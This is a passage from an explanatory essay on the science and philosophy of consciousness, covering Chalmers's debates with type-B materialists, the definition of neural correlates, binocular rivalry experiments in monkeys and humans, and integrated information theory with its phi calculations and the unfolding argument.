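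Chalmers does not claim that his dilemma refutes type-B materialism. He thinks the most reasonable response is to admit that physics does not explain phenomenal concepts either, and to accept another primitive identity for them. But a philosopher willing to do that could have accepted a primitive identity for pain at the start.

### The exchange over strong necessities

Levine, Papineau, Goff and Geoffrey Lee made a case for strong necessities in a symposium, and Chalmers (2013) replied in *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem*. Levine argued that these necessities need not be brute facts, because identities can explain them. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so if pain is a certain brain process, it is necessarily that process. Chalmers answered that the identity would then be the brute fact instead.

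Chalmers also had a new answer to Papineau's old point that identities need no explanation. He argued that although there is no question of why a thing is itself, we can still ask how two different ways of identifying it lead to the same thing. The story of the pen name answers this for Clemens and Twain, but there seems to be no answer for pain and C-fibres. Levine remarked that people might still have good reason to accept an identity without such an explanation. Chalmers allowed that they might, but held that the explanation must at least be possible if the identity is true. This is a strong requirement, and a type-B materialist has no obvious reason to accept it for the one case in dispute.

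Papineau argued that what is conceivable has nothing to do with what is possible. On Kripke's view, David Papineau could not have had a different father, yet nobody could discover by reasoning alone that his father was Owen Papineau. Chalmers replied that this necessity comes from our concept of a person, which implies that nobody could have had different parents, together with the ordinary fact that Owen was David's father. Type-B materialists can divide their own claim in the same way. The concept of identity implies that if pain is a brain process, it could not have been anything else, and they say it is simply a fact that pain is a brain process. Chalmers's reply therefore works against them only if, as he also claims, every such fact follows a priori from more basic ones.

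Goff and Papineau also suggested that the concept of experience might be "radically opaque", meaning that it reveals nothing substantial about what it refers to. In that case, we could learn little about what is possible from being able to conceive of zombies. Chalmers thinks that using such a concept would amount to pointing at a property and saying "that one", whereas Mary seems to learn something about what the property is like. He notes that Goff has argued elsewhere that concepts of experience are not opaque.

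Lee's example came from the structure of consciousness. Someone at a concert sees the stage and hears the music as part of one total experience. Either this total experience derives from the separate experiences of seeing and hearing, or those experiences derive from it, or neither derives from the other. Lee argued that whichever of these is true is necessarily true, although reasoning cannot settle which. Chalmers was inclined to think reasoning favours the total experience as more basic, but admitted that this is not obvious. He added that if reasoning left both orders of derivation open, he would accept that both are possible.

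Chalmers acknowledged that his argument from familiar cases is not a proof. He thinks that all truths that don't depend on consciousness follow a priori from the fundamental truths, together with T and I. This pattern is a reason to expect the same of truths that do depend on consciousness, and it puts type-B materialists in the awkward position of defending a single exception. Levine replied that we should expect an exception if people cannot analyse the concept of experience in terms of any other concept. Chalmers doubted that this was enough, since "red" may be equally hard to analyse and yet anything red must be coloured. But he called the issue too murky for either side to rely on.

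The complaint about a single exception is weaker than it seems, because Chalmers also makes an exception of consciousness. He thinks it is the only thing outside physics that needs basic laws of its own, and Smart objected to the danglers for much the same reason. Each side has one principle unlike anything else it accepts, so pointing this out does not show which principle is true.

Papineau has since moved further from the phenomenal concept strategy. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, he says that people feel a gap only because they cannot stop thinking about mind and brain in a dualist way, even when they accept the evidence against dualism. Commenting on a later paper by Chalmers, he calls it "highly implausible" that the difference between physical and phenomenal concepts explains why experience seems so puzzling. If he is right, materialists were mistaken to look for an explanation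 in the nature of these concepts. They would instead need a psychological explanation of why dualist thinking is so persistent, and they could then accept the identity without deriving it from anything.

### What hangs on the word "law"

Chalmers conceded in 1997 that a type-B theory would have "the same shape" as his own. Its supporters would have to look for regularities between brain processes and what people notice about their experience. They would try to reduce these to a few simple principles, which they could not derive from physics. The only difference would be that they called the principles identities. Chalmers thought "laws" made more sense, but said that if someone insisted on "identities", "after a while I will stop arguing with them".

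Baars didn't insist on calling the bridge principles either laws or identities. In conversation with Chalmers, he suggested treating it as a brute fact that people experience whatever is in the global workspace, since psychologists are used to brute facts. Chalmers thought a psychologist could reasonably stop there for the time being, though the theory would then be nonreductive. Baars also described the functions and the experience as two aspects of one thing, and Chalmers replied that something would still have to connect the aspects and explain why there are two. These differences hardly matter to someone running experiments on the workspace.

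Whether the bridge principles are laws or identities affects what experience can cause. If pain is identical to a brain process, it has all the effects of that process. A law connecting the two leaves Chalmers with the difficulties of epiphenomenalism, interactionism or Russellian monism. This is an important reason to prefer an identity, and one can accept it without treating materialism as what Hardcastle called a "prior and fundamental commitment". Chalmers himself says that most materialists hold their view because it has explained so much elsewhere.

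The two kinds of principle can also differ in what they imply about other creatures. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, a creature without C-fibres is never in pain. A law that C-fibres produce pain would allow other things to produce it too. If octopuses feel pain with quite different nerves, an identity theorist has to identify pain with something that octopuses and people share, such as a pattern of organization. A dualist could add another law, though Chalmers would not want to, because he expects the laws to be few and simple. Testing either theory on an octopus would first require a way to tell whether it was in pain.

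## What neuroscience and psychology contribute: the research programme from 1996

Finding the bridge principles takes experiments, whether the principles are laws or identities. Chalmers considers neuroscience relevant to this search, which readers sometimes miss because he also holds that no account of the brain will by itself explain experience. *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Chalmers 1998), the text of a talk from April 1996, gives neuroscience "a major role to play" in the search for a theory. In a 1997 talk to neuroscientists, published as *The Problems of Consciousness* (1998), he said that research on memory, discrimination and report does not address experience directly, but added, "I'm not saying the work is irrelevant".

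Another reason Chalmers's view needs experiments is that if a psychophysical law is a basic law that might have been different, nobody can discover it by reasoning alone. Researchers have to find out what a person's brain is doing and what the person is experiencing at the same moment, in many different situations, and look for the pattern.

### The six projects

In 2004 Chalmers divided this work into six projects. The first is to explain the third-person data. One of his examples is Crick and Koch's theory of binding by synchronous firing. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues, who in 1989 recorded from neurons about seven millimetres apart in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. The neurons fired in synchrony when one long bar of light swept across the regions they responded to, but not when two short bars crossed those regions in opposite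 directions. The researchers could use this as evidence about how the brain groups the parts of an object without deciding what the cats experienced, if anything.

The second project compares conscious and unconscious versions of the same ability. The neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a patient, D.F., who could not recognise shapes after brain damage. She could not identify the orientation of a slot by looking at it, but she could easily post an envelope through it. Patients with a different injury can identify an object but cannot reach for it properly. Milner and Goodale proposed that one visual pathway in the brain, the ventral stream, supports conscious sight, while another, the dorsal stream, guides movement unconsciously. Unconscious processing also seems to have limits. According to research Chalmers cites, people can process the meaning of a single word they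 do not consciously see, but not the meaning of a complex phrase.

In the third project, researchers investigate what people are conscious of. Some people with synaesthesia say that each letter or numeral has its own colour, even when the ink is black. They might see the colours or only associate them with the characters. In 2001 V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard showed synaesthetes displays in which characters of one kind formed a simple shape among other characters. The synaesthetes found the shape more easily than other people did, just as anyone would find it more easily if it were printed in a different colour. This suggests that synaesthetes see the colours they report.

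The fourth project, which Chalmers considers the core of current research, is the search for neural correlates of consciousness. His main example is a series of recordings from monkeys by Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist then at Baylor College of Medicine.

These four projects mostly produce separate facts about particular abilities and brain areas. In the fifth project, researchers look for more general principles that would let them predict someone's experience from their brain state. The psychiatrist Allan Hobson, for example, placed waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep in different regions of a three-dimensional space of neurochemical activity. The sixth project is to infer fundamental principles of the kind Chalmers had called for in 1995. He thought it unreasonable to expect these soon, and left open whether anyone would ever find them.

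Chalmers also said that researchers could pursue all six projects without settling the mind–body problem. They could regard the final principles as laws connecting two different kinds of thing, as laws connecting two aspects of one thing, or as grounds for identifying experiences with physical properties. For many purposes, they could treat the principles as principles of correlation. His claim is plausible when researchers are comparing brain recordings with reports. It is less clear for the sixth project, because an identity theorist might stop at a complicated fact about neurons, whereas Chalmers would keep looking for something simpler to explain it.

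The easiest way to find out what someone is experiencing is to ask, but this works only with humans. The most informative recordings come from single neurons, and researchers can seldom put electrodes into a human brain except during treatment for an illness. To address this, Logothetis trained monkeys to do something like reporting.

### Defining a neural correlate

*What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (Chalmers 2000) gave the definition that most researchers now use. A neural system N is a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) if a given state of N is enough, under conditions C, for a corresponding state of consciousness, and no smaller part of N would be enough. The state of consciousness can be general, such as dreaming, or specific, such as seeing a horizontal line. For specific states, Chalmers also required the contents to match, so that when N represents a horizontal line,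 the person experiences one.

Chalmers did not require N's activity to be necessary for the experience, because two separate systems might each be able to produce pain. He asked for the smallest sufficient system because otherwise the whole brain would count as a correlate of every conscious state.

Conditions C are the difficult part of the definition. The rest of the brain has to be working normally, since hardly anyone thinks that a piece of temporal cortex kept active in a jar would have experiences. But in ordinary vision, every stage from the retina onwards carries much the same information about the scene, so all of them would qualify. Researchers therefore need situations in which the stages carry different information. Chalmers allowed unusual stimuli and limited stimulation of the brain, but not brain damage, because an injury can change which system is the correlate. For example,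 N might support experience only by sending signals to some other area. If a lesion destroyed that area, N might remain active without any experience, even though it was the correlate before the injury. Chalmers therefore treats cases like D.F.'s as indirect evidence about healthy brains.

### Binocular rivalry in monkeys

Binocular rivalry separates what the eyes receive from what a person sees. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although neither picture changes. Brain activity that changes with what the person sees is a candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), while activity that stays the same is probably registering the stimulus.

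Leopold and Logothetis, in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (1996), trained two monkeys to press levers to indicate which way a striped pattern tilted. They then showed one eye stripes at right angles to those shown to the other, and recorded from single neurons while the monkeys kept responding.

The monkeys might have been pressing levers at random, so the experimenters checked their answers in three ways. They sometimes replaced the conflicting patterns with a single one, so that there was a correct answer, and the monkeys were right more than 95 per cent of the time on those trials. The intervals between switches varied as they do in human observers. Changing the contrast of one eye's pattern also had the same effect on monkeys as on people. The monkeys were therefore very likely reporting a real alternation in how they processed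 the pictures.

*Single units and conscious vision* (Logothetis, 1998) combined these results with recordings from other brain areas. The table is ordered from early visual areas in the cortex to areas that respond to whole objects and faces.

| Visual area | Cells whose firing changed with the monkey's report |
|---|---|
| V1 and V2, the first cortical stages | 6 of 33 (18 per cent) |
| V4, an intermediate area for form | 26 of 68 (38 per cent) |
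| MT, an area for motion | 43 per cent |
| Inferior temporal cortex and superior temporal sulcus | about 90 per cent |

The trend is striking, but the figures need some care. The experimenters could not tell V1 cells from V2 cells without examining the tissue, so the first figure does not apply to V1 alone. They used striped patterns for the first two rows, moving patterns for MT, and a sunburst design paired with pictures such as faces and animals for the last row. The cells in the second column also behaved differently from one another. Of the 26 V4 cells in that column, 12 fired most when the monkey reported the orientation they preferred, six fired most when that orientation was hidden from view, and eight had shown no preference when both eyes saw the same pattern. So fewer than one in five of all the V4 cells behaved as expected if their firing simply reflected what the monkey saw.

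The temporal areas fit that simple account better, because Logothetis found no cells there that fired only when their preferred image was hidden. He suggested that activity in these areas might be the physiological correlate of conscious perception, but said it was unclear whether the activity of even the best-matching cells was necessary and sufficient for awareness.

### The assumption in the argument

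Nobody measured the monkeys' experiences. In his 1996 talk, Chalmers said that an instrument he called a "consciousness meter" would make the search for neural correlates easy, but that there seem to be reasons of principle why nobody can build one. Researchers instead rely on criteria such as verbal report, which he called pre-experimental bridging principles. He reconstructed the reasoning behind the search like this:

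1. Consciousness goes with global availability. (assumed)
2. Global availability goes with neural process N. (found by experiment)
3. Therefore, consciousness goes with neural process N.

In the monkey experiments, the lever presses show which picture is available to guide the monkey's voluntary behaviour, and the recordings show that certain temporal cells fire along with this availability. The conclusion that these cells fire when the monkey consciously sees the picture also depends on the premise that links such availability to consciousness. Chalmers says that if a monkey could press a lever in response to a red light but could do nothing else with the information, we would suspect that the connection was unconscious. A flexible response is better evidence of consciousness, but it is still behaviour.

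The first premise leads researchers to look for processes that accompany availability, so they will find the mechanisms that make information available. Chalmers listed twenty proposed correlates, including 40-hertz oscillations and Baars's global workspace, and observed that many seemed to be such mechanisms. He thought this helped explain why the workspace idea fits almost any proposal about consciousness. The fit is therefore weak evidence that availability is what matters for experience, because the researchers had assumed that it was.

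A correlate cannot replace the criterion researchers used to find it. Suppose that 40-hertz oscillations accompany availability in every healthy human brain. It would not follow that oscillations in a test tube come with experience, and Chalmers thought they almost certainly would not. A patient who shows the oscillations but cannot respond in any way presents a less extreme version of the same difficulty. The oscillations would be suggestive evidence of consciousness, especially if the rest of the brain was working normally.

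Crick and Koch argued that V1 is not part of the neural correlate of visual experience because its neurons do not project to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in controlling behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block objected that they had confused experience with access to information. Chalmers replied that their reasoning may be good if experience goes with the direct availability of information for control, because an area with no direct connection to the control systems is unlikely to make information available in this way. Block could accept that reply and still reject the conclusion, because he disputes the premise that experience goes with direct availability.

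### What later experiments changed

The cell counts suggested that early visual areas contribute little to what people see during rivalry, but human brain imaging complicated this. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. According to *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network that predicts alternation rate*, the fMRI signal in areas as early as V1 changes with the picture people report seeing. If one eye is shown a high-contrast pattern and the other a low-contrast one, the signal rises when people see the high-contrast pattern and falls when they see the other.

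Researchers have even found signals that follow the percept in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex. *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry* (2023), a study of human volunteers, describes signals that followed the dominant eye in three of these relays. But according to *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning*, recordings from single neurons in the same structure have not detected any that follow the percept.

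fMRI and recordings of neurons' firing may disagree because they measure different things. In 2008 Alexander Maier and colleagues used both in the same monkeys, with a display that made a target disappear from view while it was still on the screen. The fMRI signal in V1 fell when the target disappeared, but the neurons there kept firing at nearly the same rate. The fMRI signal may therefore reflect input from other areas as well as local firing. Human imaging shows that early visual areas are involved in rivalry, but it does not show that they are part of a minimal correlate.

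A further problem is that people who report a switch also notice it, decide which button to press and move a finger. Brain activity during a reported switch could come from any of these steps. Researchers have tried to solve this with "no-report" experiments, in which they infer what a subject sees from something the subject does involuntarily or for another reason. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues used patterns that drifted in opposite directions, because people's eyes involuntarily follow the pattern they see. They first checked that eye movements and pupil size agreed with people's reports, then asked the same people simply to watch. Switches still came with activity at the back of the brain and in the parietal lobes, but the difference in frontal activity disappeared.

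Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao studied the temporal cortex of monkeys again in 2020. They put a different moving dot on each eye's picture, so that the dot a monkey's gaze followed revealed which picture it saw. The activity of many face-responsive cells still matched the percept, which suggests that Logothetis's result did not depend on the levers. But Hesse and Tsao could also decode the unseen picture from the same population of cells. This makes it harder to claim that the monkey experiences whatever these cells represent.

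The frontal results are less settled. In 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues used eye movements in the same way with monkeys and could tell from prefrontal neurons which direction of motion the animals saw. This does not directly contradict Frässle's result, because small groups of neurons can carry information that fMRI misses. Block pointed out in 2019 that people who have no task may still notice the switches and think about them. Removing the report therefore does not remove all the cognitive activity that normally accompanies experience.

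No-report experiments still depend on reports. Frässle's team could use eye movements as a sign of what people saw only because the movements had matched people's reports. If someone's eyes kept following a pattern they had stopped experiencing, the experimenters would not find out without asking.

### Criticisms of the definition

The philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson emphasise the role of the body and movement in perception. In a 1998 paper with the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, they argued against assuming that the content of a person's experience must also be the content of some part of the brain. Chalmers replied that the brain's representation of a shape need not itself have that shape. Because people can describe what they see and act on it, he expected their brains to represent the same contents, though perhaps across several systems rather than in one identifiable area.

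Noë and Thompson developed their objection in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (2004). A cell in the visual cortex might respond to a vertical edge in one small region of the visual field, but someone who sees a vertical edge sees it as part of an object, against a background and from a certain point of view. The cell's content is much poorer than the experience's, even if the two always occur together. This is a good objection to inferring the content of an experience from the responses of single cells, which is how Chalmers interprets Logothetis's work. It is less damaging to his general definition, which requires only that a state of the system be sufficient for the experience. But Chalmers wanted the contents to match because researchers who knew how neural contents correspond to experienced ones could predict experiences they had not yet studied, which they could not do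 from an arbitrary list of pairs.

Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, accepts much of the definition but finds four problems with it. First, it identifies the correlate with a system, but a system can exist without ever being in the relevant state. Someone who never tastes jackfruit may still have a brain system that could produce the taste. An anaesthetist wants to know whether a patient is in pain now, not whether the patient could be. Fink says identifying the correlate with a state or process easily fixes this problem.

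Second, if a neural state is sufficient but not necessary for pain, its absence does not show that a patient feels no pain, because another state might also produce it. This would be a serious limitation during surgery. But the uncertainty arises partly because brains may produce pain in several ways, and a new definition would not tell us how many.

Fink's other two objections concern how researchers compare hypotheses. They often speak of "the" NCC, as though there were only one, while Chalmers allows several. If two systems might each be sufficient for the same experience, evidence for one is not evidence against the other, so it is hard to design an experiment that would confirm one hypothesis and refute its rival. A hypothesis still fails under Chalmers's definition if the supposedly sufficient state occurs under normal conditions without the experience.

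Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, builds a method on this feature of the definition. Researchers usually look for correlates by contrastive analysis, comparing brain activity when people see a stimulus with activity when they do not. The difference may include processes such as memory and decision-making as well as consciousness. Kleiner instead proposes collecting pairs, each consisting of a neural system's state and the state of consciousness that occurred with it.

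Suppose a set of cells is in exactly the same state when someone sees a face as when they see a house. That state cannot be sufficient for either experience, so the set fails as a correlate of the difference between them. If a larger system passes this test, researchers can check whether some part of it also passes, because a correlate is defined as the smallest system that does. Real recordings are noisy, so Kleiner adds statistical procedures to decide which state a system was in. He proves that his method does at least as well as contrastive analysis on the same data, as far as the logic of measurement goes, and argues that it may reduce the problem of irrelevant processes.

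The paper is purely theoretical. Its method requires researchers to know which state of consciousness occurred in each trial, which Kleiner explains they usually infer from button presses, other reports or behaviour such as reaction times. His mathematics improves the step from these inferred experiences to the neural correlate, but it does not provide the criterion for inferring them.

### Can experiments choose between bridge principles?

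An old dispute about unconscious perception shows why the criterion matters. Suppose an experimenter flashes one of two words so briefly that a participant says she saw nothing, but when she has to guess which word it was, she is right 65 per cent of the time. A researcher who relies on her report will say that she perceived the word unconsciously. Another may say that anyone who can tell the words apart must have been faintly conscious of them, and that she was too cautious to say so. Both accept the same percentages, and scanning her brain would not settle the dispute, because each could interpret the results to fit their own view.

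Theories of consciousness can differ in their criteria for experience. One theorist might hold that people experience whatever is globally available, and another that they experience whatever their visual system represents stably enough, whether or not it is available. The first looks for the neural process that accompanies availability, and the second for the process that accompanies stable representation. Suppose both find it, and a person's brain then stably represents a picture that the person cannot report or use. The first theorist would say that the person did not experience the picture, and the second that they experienced it but could not report it. Chalmers calls it "a deep problem for the field" that experiments cannot test the ultimate criteria, because researchers need those criteria to interpret any result. He thinks the problem affects reductionists as much as their opponents.

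Chalmers made one possible exception, for experiments that researchers perform on themselves. A neuroscientist looking at rival pictures in a scanner knows when what she sees changes, without having to interpret anyone's behaviour. Chalmers imagined Robinson Crusoe making considerable progress with the latest scanner on his desert island. If Crusoe found that he could report and act on whatever he experienced, he could use reports as a guide to other people's experiences, but he would be generalising from one case. His findings would also tell him little about whether people have experiences they cannot report, because he could report any experience he noticed in himself and would have no first-person evidence of any he did not notice.

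Researchers can also revise their criteria in response to evidence. People with blindsight, usually caused by damage to V1, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. A simple rule that usable information is conscious would imply that they see it. Chalmers suggested restricting the rule to directly available information, since these patients have to be prompted to guess. In the synaesthesia experiment, by contrast, Ramachandran and Hubbard's measurement of performance supported a report that others might have doubted.

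Other sciences have begun with measures they could not check independently. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists learned to measure temperature without already having a reliable thermometer. In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type but different construction agreed, and rejected types that failed. Consciousness researchers can do something similar with reports, eye movements, confidence ratings and performance. If one measure keeps disagreeing with several others that agree across many situations, researchers have a reason to doubt it.

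This kind of adjustment can eliminate careless criteria, but it may not decide the hardest cases. The two theorists above agree about everything people can report and disagree about what lies beyond that, where the usual measures no longer agree. They could still compare their principles for simplicity, and Chalmers thinks we would have good reason to accept the simplest set that predicts the data about experience. This would count against a principle that needed a new exception for every disorder. But each theorist first has to decide which experiences are among the data, and it isn't obvious how simplicity could help with that.

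### Dennett's and Varela's answers

Dennett proposed a method he called heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience from the outside. A researcher records what people say about their experiences, asks questions to clarify what they mean, and treats the result as an account of how things seem to them, without assuming that it is true. If a woman watching rival pictures says that the face has vanished, the data include her statement and her belief that it has vanished from view. Scientists then have to explain why she believes this.

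Dennett and Chalmers could run the same rivalry experiment, but they disagree about what it is evidence of. Chalmers treats the woman's statement, like a patient's report of pain, as evidence of an experience that also needs explaining. In 2003 Dennett replied that experiences can differ from beliefs about them in only two ways. She might have experiences that she does not believe she has, but these would be as inaccessible to her as to everyone else. Or she might believe she has experiences that she does not have, in which case only the belief would need explaining.

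This is a good argument against relying on experiences that even the subject knows nothing about. It does not show that when her belief is true, only the belief needs explaining. Psychologists may explain someone's belief that it is raining, but meteorologists still have to explain the rain. Dennett thinks there is nothing comparable to the rain here, but that is his position in the larger dispute, and the method does not establish it. Heterophenomenology would remove the difficulty about unreportable experiences, but only because it excludes them from the data from the start.

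The Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela agreed with Chalmers that science cannot do without experience, but thought researchers were bad at collecting evidence about it. In 1996 he proposed neurophenomenology, which combines brain recording with trained observation of one's own experience. He drew on the tradition of the philosopher Edmund Husserl and wanted descriptions of experience and models of the brain to guide and correct each other.

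Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues tried this in 2002. They repeatedly showed people a pattern from which a three-dimensional shape emerges, and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. The participants first practised the task and developed their own descriptions of how prepared they had felt just before the pattern appeared. Lutz's team grouped the trials by these descriptions, whereas researchers usually average over such differences and treat them as noise. The groups differed in the synchrony of activity at the front of the head before the pattern appeared, and participants responded faster when they had felt prepared. The experimenters would have missed these differences if they had averaged all the trials together.

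Training can also teach people to describe what a theory leads them to expect, and the introspective psychology of the nineteenth century collapsed when rival schools could not agree about what they observed. Paying attention to an experience may also change it. In *First-Person Methods in the Science of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1999) wondered how reliable an observer in a red-hot rage could be, and whether cultivating a detached attitude to an emotion would alter the emotion. He still expected some progress, because researchers can now use behaviour and brain recordings to find out when people's descriptions are reliable. Neurophenomenology gives researchers more detailed reports, but it still depends on careful reports being a guide to experience.

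Better reports would also need a better notation. A psychophysical law has to describe experience precisely enough to connect it with a physical quantity, and ordinary phrases like "a sharp pain" are too vague. In 1999 Chalmers said the greatest challenge facing the field was to develop such notations and better methods of observation. He later suggested that researchers could use numerical scales, as they do for colours, or describe a whole visual experience geometrically. They could also specify an experience by its place in an information space, or describe what it represents, such as a yellow cup. Chalmers expected all of these to have limitations, and did not know which a fundamental law would use.

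## Theories that state a mathematical law of consciousness, from 2004

In 2004 the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published the first outline of integrated information theory (IIT), which has both a notation for experience and a formula connecting experience with physical systems. It is the best-known attempt to write down the kind of principle Chalmers had asked for, one that applies to all physical systems and not just to brains. IIT grew out of Tononi's work with Gerald Edelman in the late 1990s. They observed that every experience is a single whole and also one of a vast number of possible experiences, and suggested that the brain activity behind it should have the same two properties. This hypothesis did not specify what is sufficient for consciousness, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory*, but IIT does.

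### From features of experience to requirements on matter

Tononi starts from experience, whereas most researchers start from the brain and try to work towards experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and match each with a requirement on the physical system.

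| Property | The experience | The physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is this specific experience | picks out a specific past and future state of itself |
| Integration | is one whole | loses something however one divides it |
| Exclusion | has definite borders | consists of one definite set of units |
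| Composition | has parts that are related | contains subsets whose causes and effects overlap |

For example, someone looking at a white wall experiences its left and right sides together (integration) and does not see the wall behind their head (exclusion).

Albantakis and colleagues regard all five properties as irrefutable, but Barrett and colleagues think one of them, exclusion, is a reasonable assumption that is not obvious from introspection. The step from the properties to the requirements is less secure. Albantakis and colleagues describe it as an "inference to a good explanation", not a deduction. They also argue that a system that meets the requirements needs nothing else to be conscious, because experience has no other essential properties. But the unity of a causal network is only a physical counterpart of the unity of experience, and a network could conceivably have one without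 the other.

### Calculating phi for two units

In a simple example, two units, A and B, are each either on (1) or off (0) and swap states at every step. If A is on and B is off now, A was off and B was on one step ago, and the same will be true one step from now.

To find out whether the pair forms one system, a theorist replaces the influence of one unit on another with random noise and calculates how much this reduces the system's hold over its own past and future. While the connections are intact, the next state is certain. If noise replaces A's influence on B, the probability that B will be on falls from 1 to 1/2. The formula for the loss is

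φ = p log₂(p/p′)

where p is the probability of the state with the connections intact and p′ is its probability after the cut. Here the loss is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. The theorist does a similar calculation for the previous state, takes the smaller of the two results, and repeats this for every way of cutting the system. The system's integrated information, φ (small phi), is the loss from the least damaging cut, after an adjustment for how many connections each cut affects. Every cut damages the swapping pair, so its φ is above zero.

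If instead A sends its state to B but B sends nothing back, putting noise on the path from B to A changes nothing, because B had no influence on A. The least damaging cut therefore makes no difference, and φ is zero. φ is also zero for any purely feedforward system, in which signals move only from input towards output. However large the system is, its later units have no influence on its earlier ones, so there is always a cut that makes no difference. According to the theory, no such system is conscious as a whole.

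When overlapping sets of units all have some integration, the exclusion requirement selects the one with the most. In a three-unit example from the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, two of the units together have a φ of 0.17, all three have 0.13, and one of the pair alone has 0.04, so the theory counts the pair as conscious but not the set of three.

The remaining calculation describes the experience. In the swapping pair, A's being on implies that B was on a step ago and will be on a step from now. Albantakis and colleagues call this link between a cause and an effect a distinction. Its value is 1, again because noise would reduce each probability from 1 to 1/2. B gives rise to another distinction, about A. The theory also counts relations, which are overlaps between causes and effects, and this system has two of them, each with a value of 1. McQueen, Durham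 and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, add these up to get the pair's total, Φ (big phi):

Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

The distinctions and relations together make up the system's cause-effect structure. According to the theory, this structure is the experience, and Φ is the amount of consciousness. Φ depends far more on how the units are connected than on how many there are. In the published simulations, six units that pass signals around a ring have a Φ of 7.65, while six units in a more varied lattice have over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

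### How close this is to what Chalmers wanted

Like Chalmers, Tononi takes the existence of experience as given and looks for a principle that holds everywhere. His theory also contains something like structural coherence, in a much more specific form. In a grid of neurons where each is connected to its neighbours, dividing a group of adjacent neurons always cuts a connection, so the group contributes to the cause-effect structure, while a group with a gap in it does not. Andrew Haun and Tononi pointed out in 2019 that the adjacent groups overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a person's visual field, and proposed that this is why visual experience seems spread out in space. Barrett and colleagues note that no other major theory has an account of this. A critic could still say, as Chalmers did about colour, that the pattern explains how the experience is arranged but not why there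 is any experience.

Albantakis and colleagues would answer that the structure and the experience are the same thing, since they propose an "explanatory identity" and deny that they are matching up two things. But a dualist can use the same mathematics. Chalmers and McQueen's *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) suggests a law on which any system with Φ above some threshold has a corresponding state of consciousness, much as any mass in Newton's physics has a corresponding gravitational field. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either reading. Chalmers would have reason to call the theory nonreductive in any case, because the identity comes partly from introspection and does not follow from physics.

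It is less clear that the theory is as simple as Chalmers expected a basic law to be. Its measure of the difference between probabilities has changed in almost every version. Chalmers and McQueen used the 2014 version and calculated a Φ of 1 for the same swapping pair. They also treated the pair's four possible states as four different experiences, whereas in the current version all four have the same structure and so count as one experience. These changes came mainly from attempts to translate the five properties into mathematics more accurately.

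Integrated information theory (IIT) departs most clearly from Chalmers on organizational invariance, his principle that a silicon copy of a brain would have the same experiences as the original. Chalmers considers only how the chips affect one another. In IIT, what happens inside the chips also matters, because a theorist has to search every scale, from molecules to brain regions, for the one where integration is greatest. If parts inside the chips formed more integrated systems than the network of chips did, the network as a whole would have no experience. The copy would still describe vivid experiences, which is the outcome Chalmers's fading-qualia argument was meant to make hard to believe.

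The theory is also difficult to apply to a real brain, because someone has to divide the tissue into separate units, time into steps, and each unit's activity into a list of possible states. The rule is to choose the division that gives the most integration, but Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is still not well defined for real physical systems, and say that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers have calculated only proxies for Φ, which do not approximate it. Barrett and colleagues also think the theory would need to be reformulated using continuous fields to fit modern physics.

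### Same reports, different phi

Some critics argue that no experiment could test the theory, because it claims that feedforward systems are never conscious. Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the best-known argument of this kind, the unfolding argument, in 2019.

A feedback loop lets a network use the same units repeatedly. As *Time consciousness* explains, an engineer can get the same result without the loop by adding extra layers of units. For example, an alarm might consist of one unit that turns on when it receives a signal and then stays on, because it also receives its own output. Over three moments, a row of three units can do the same job. Each unit turns on if it receives a signal or if the unit before it was on, and the last one gives the answer. The loop can have a φ above zero, but the row as a whole has a φ of zero. The argument then runs:

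1. Researchers find out what subjects experience from their reports and other behaviour.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.
3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. According to IIT, the network with feedback may be conscious, but the feedforward one is not.
5. No experiment can support this difference, so the theory is either false or outside science.

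The argument also applies to recurrent processing theory, which holds that consciousness depends on feedback between brain areas. *When philosophical nuance matters* replies that neither theory ties consciousness to biological material. Both allow anything with the right network structure to be conscious, so their supporters disagree with Doerig's side mainly about how much of the detail in a system's organization matters. *Time consciousness* traces the dispute to the assumption that inputs and outputs occur at separate moments, an assumption that suits those who think perception comes in discrete steps.

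Johannes Kleiner and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel make a more general argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). They divide experimental data into reports and data about the system's workings. Researchers infer what the subject experiences from the reports, and use the theory to predict it from the data about the system's workings. If the inferred and predicted experiences differ, the experiment counts against the theory.

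Suppose a woman sees a red light and says so, and a theory correctly predicts that she experiences red. Suppose she is then replaced by a system that gives the same report but works differently, so that the theory predicts no experience. Researchers would still infer from the report that the subject sees red, and the prediction would contradict that inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if such a substitute exists for every possible report, either all the inferences are wrong or the theory is already false. A theorist could avoid this result by making the predictions depend only on the reports, but a theory that people experience exactly what they report would pass every test, because researchers would be comparing the reports with themselves.

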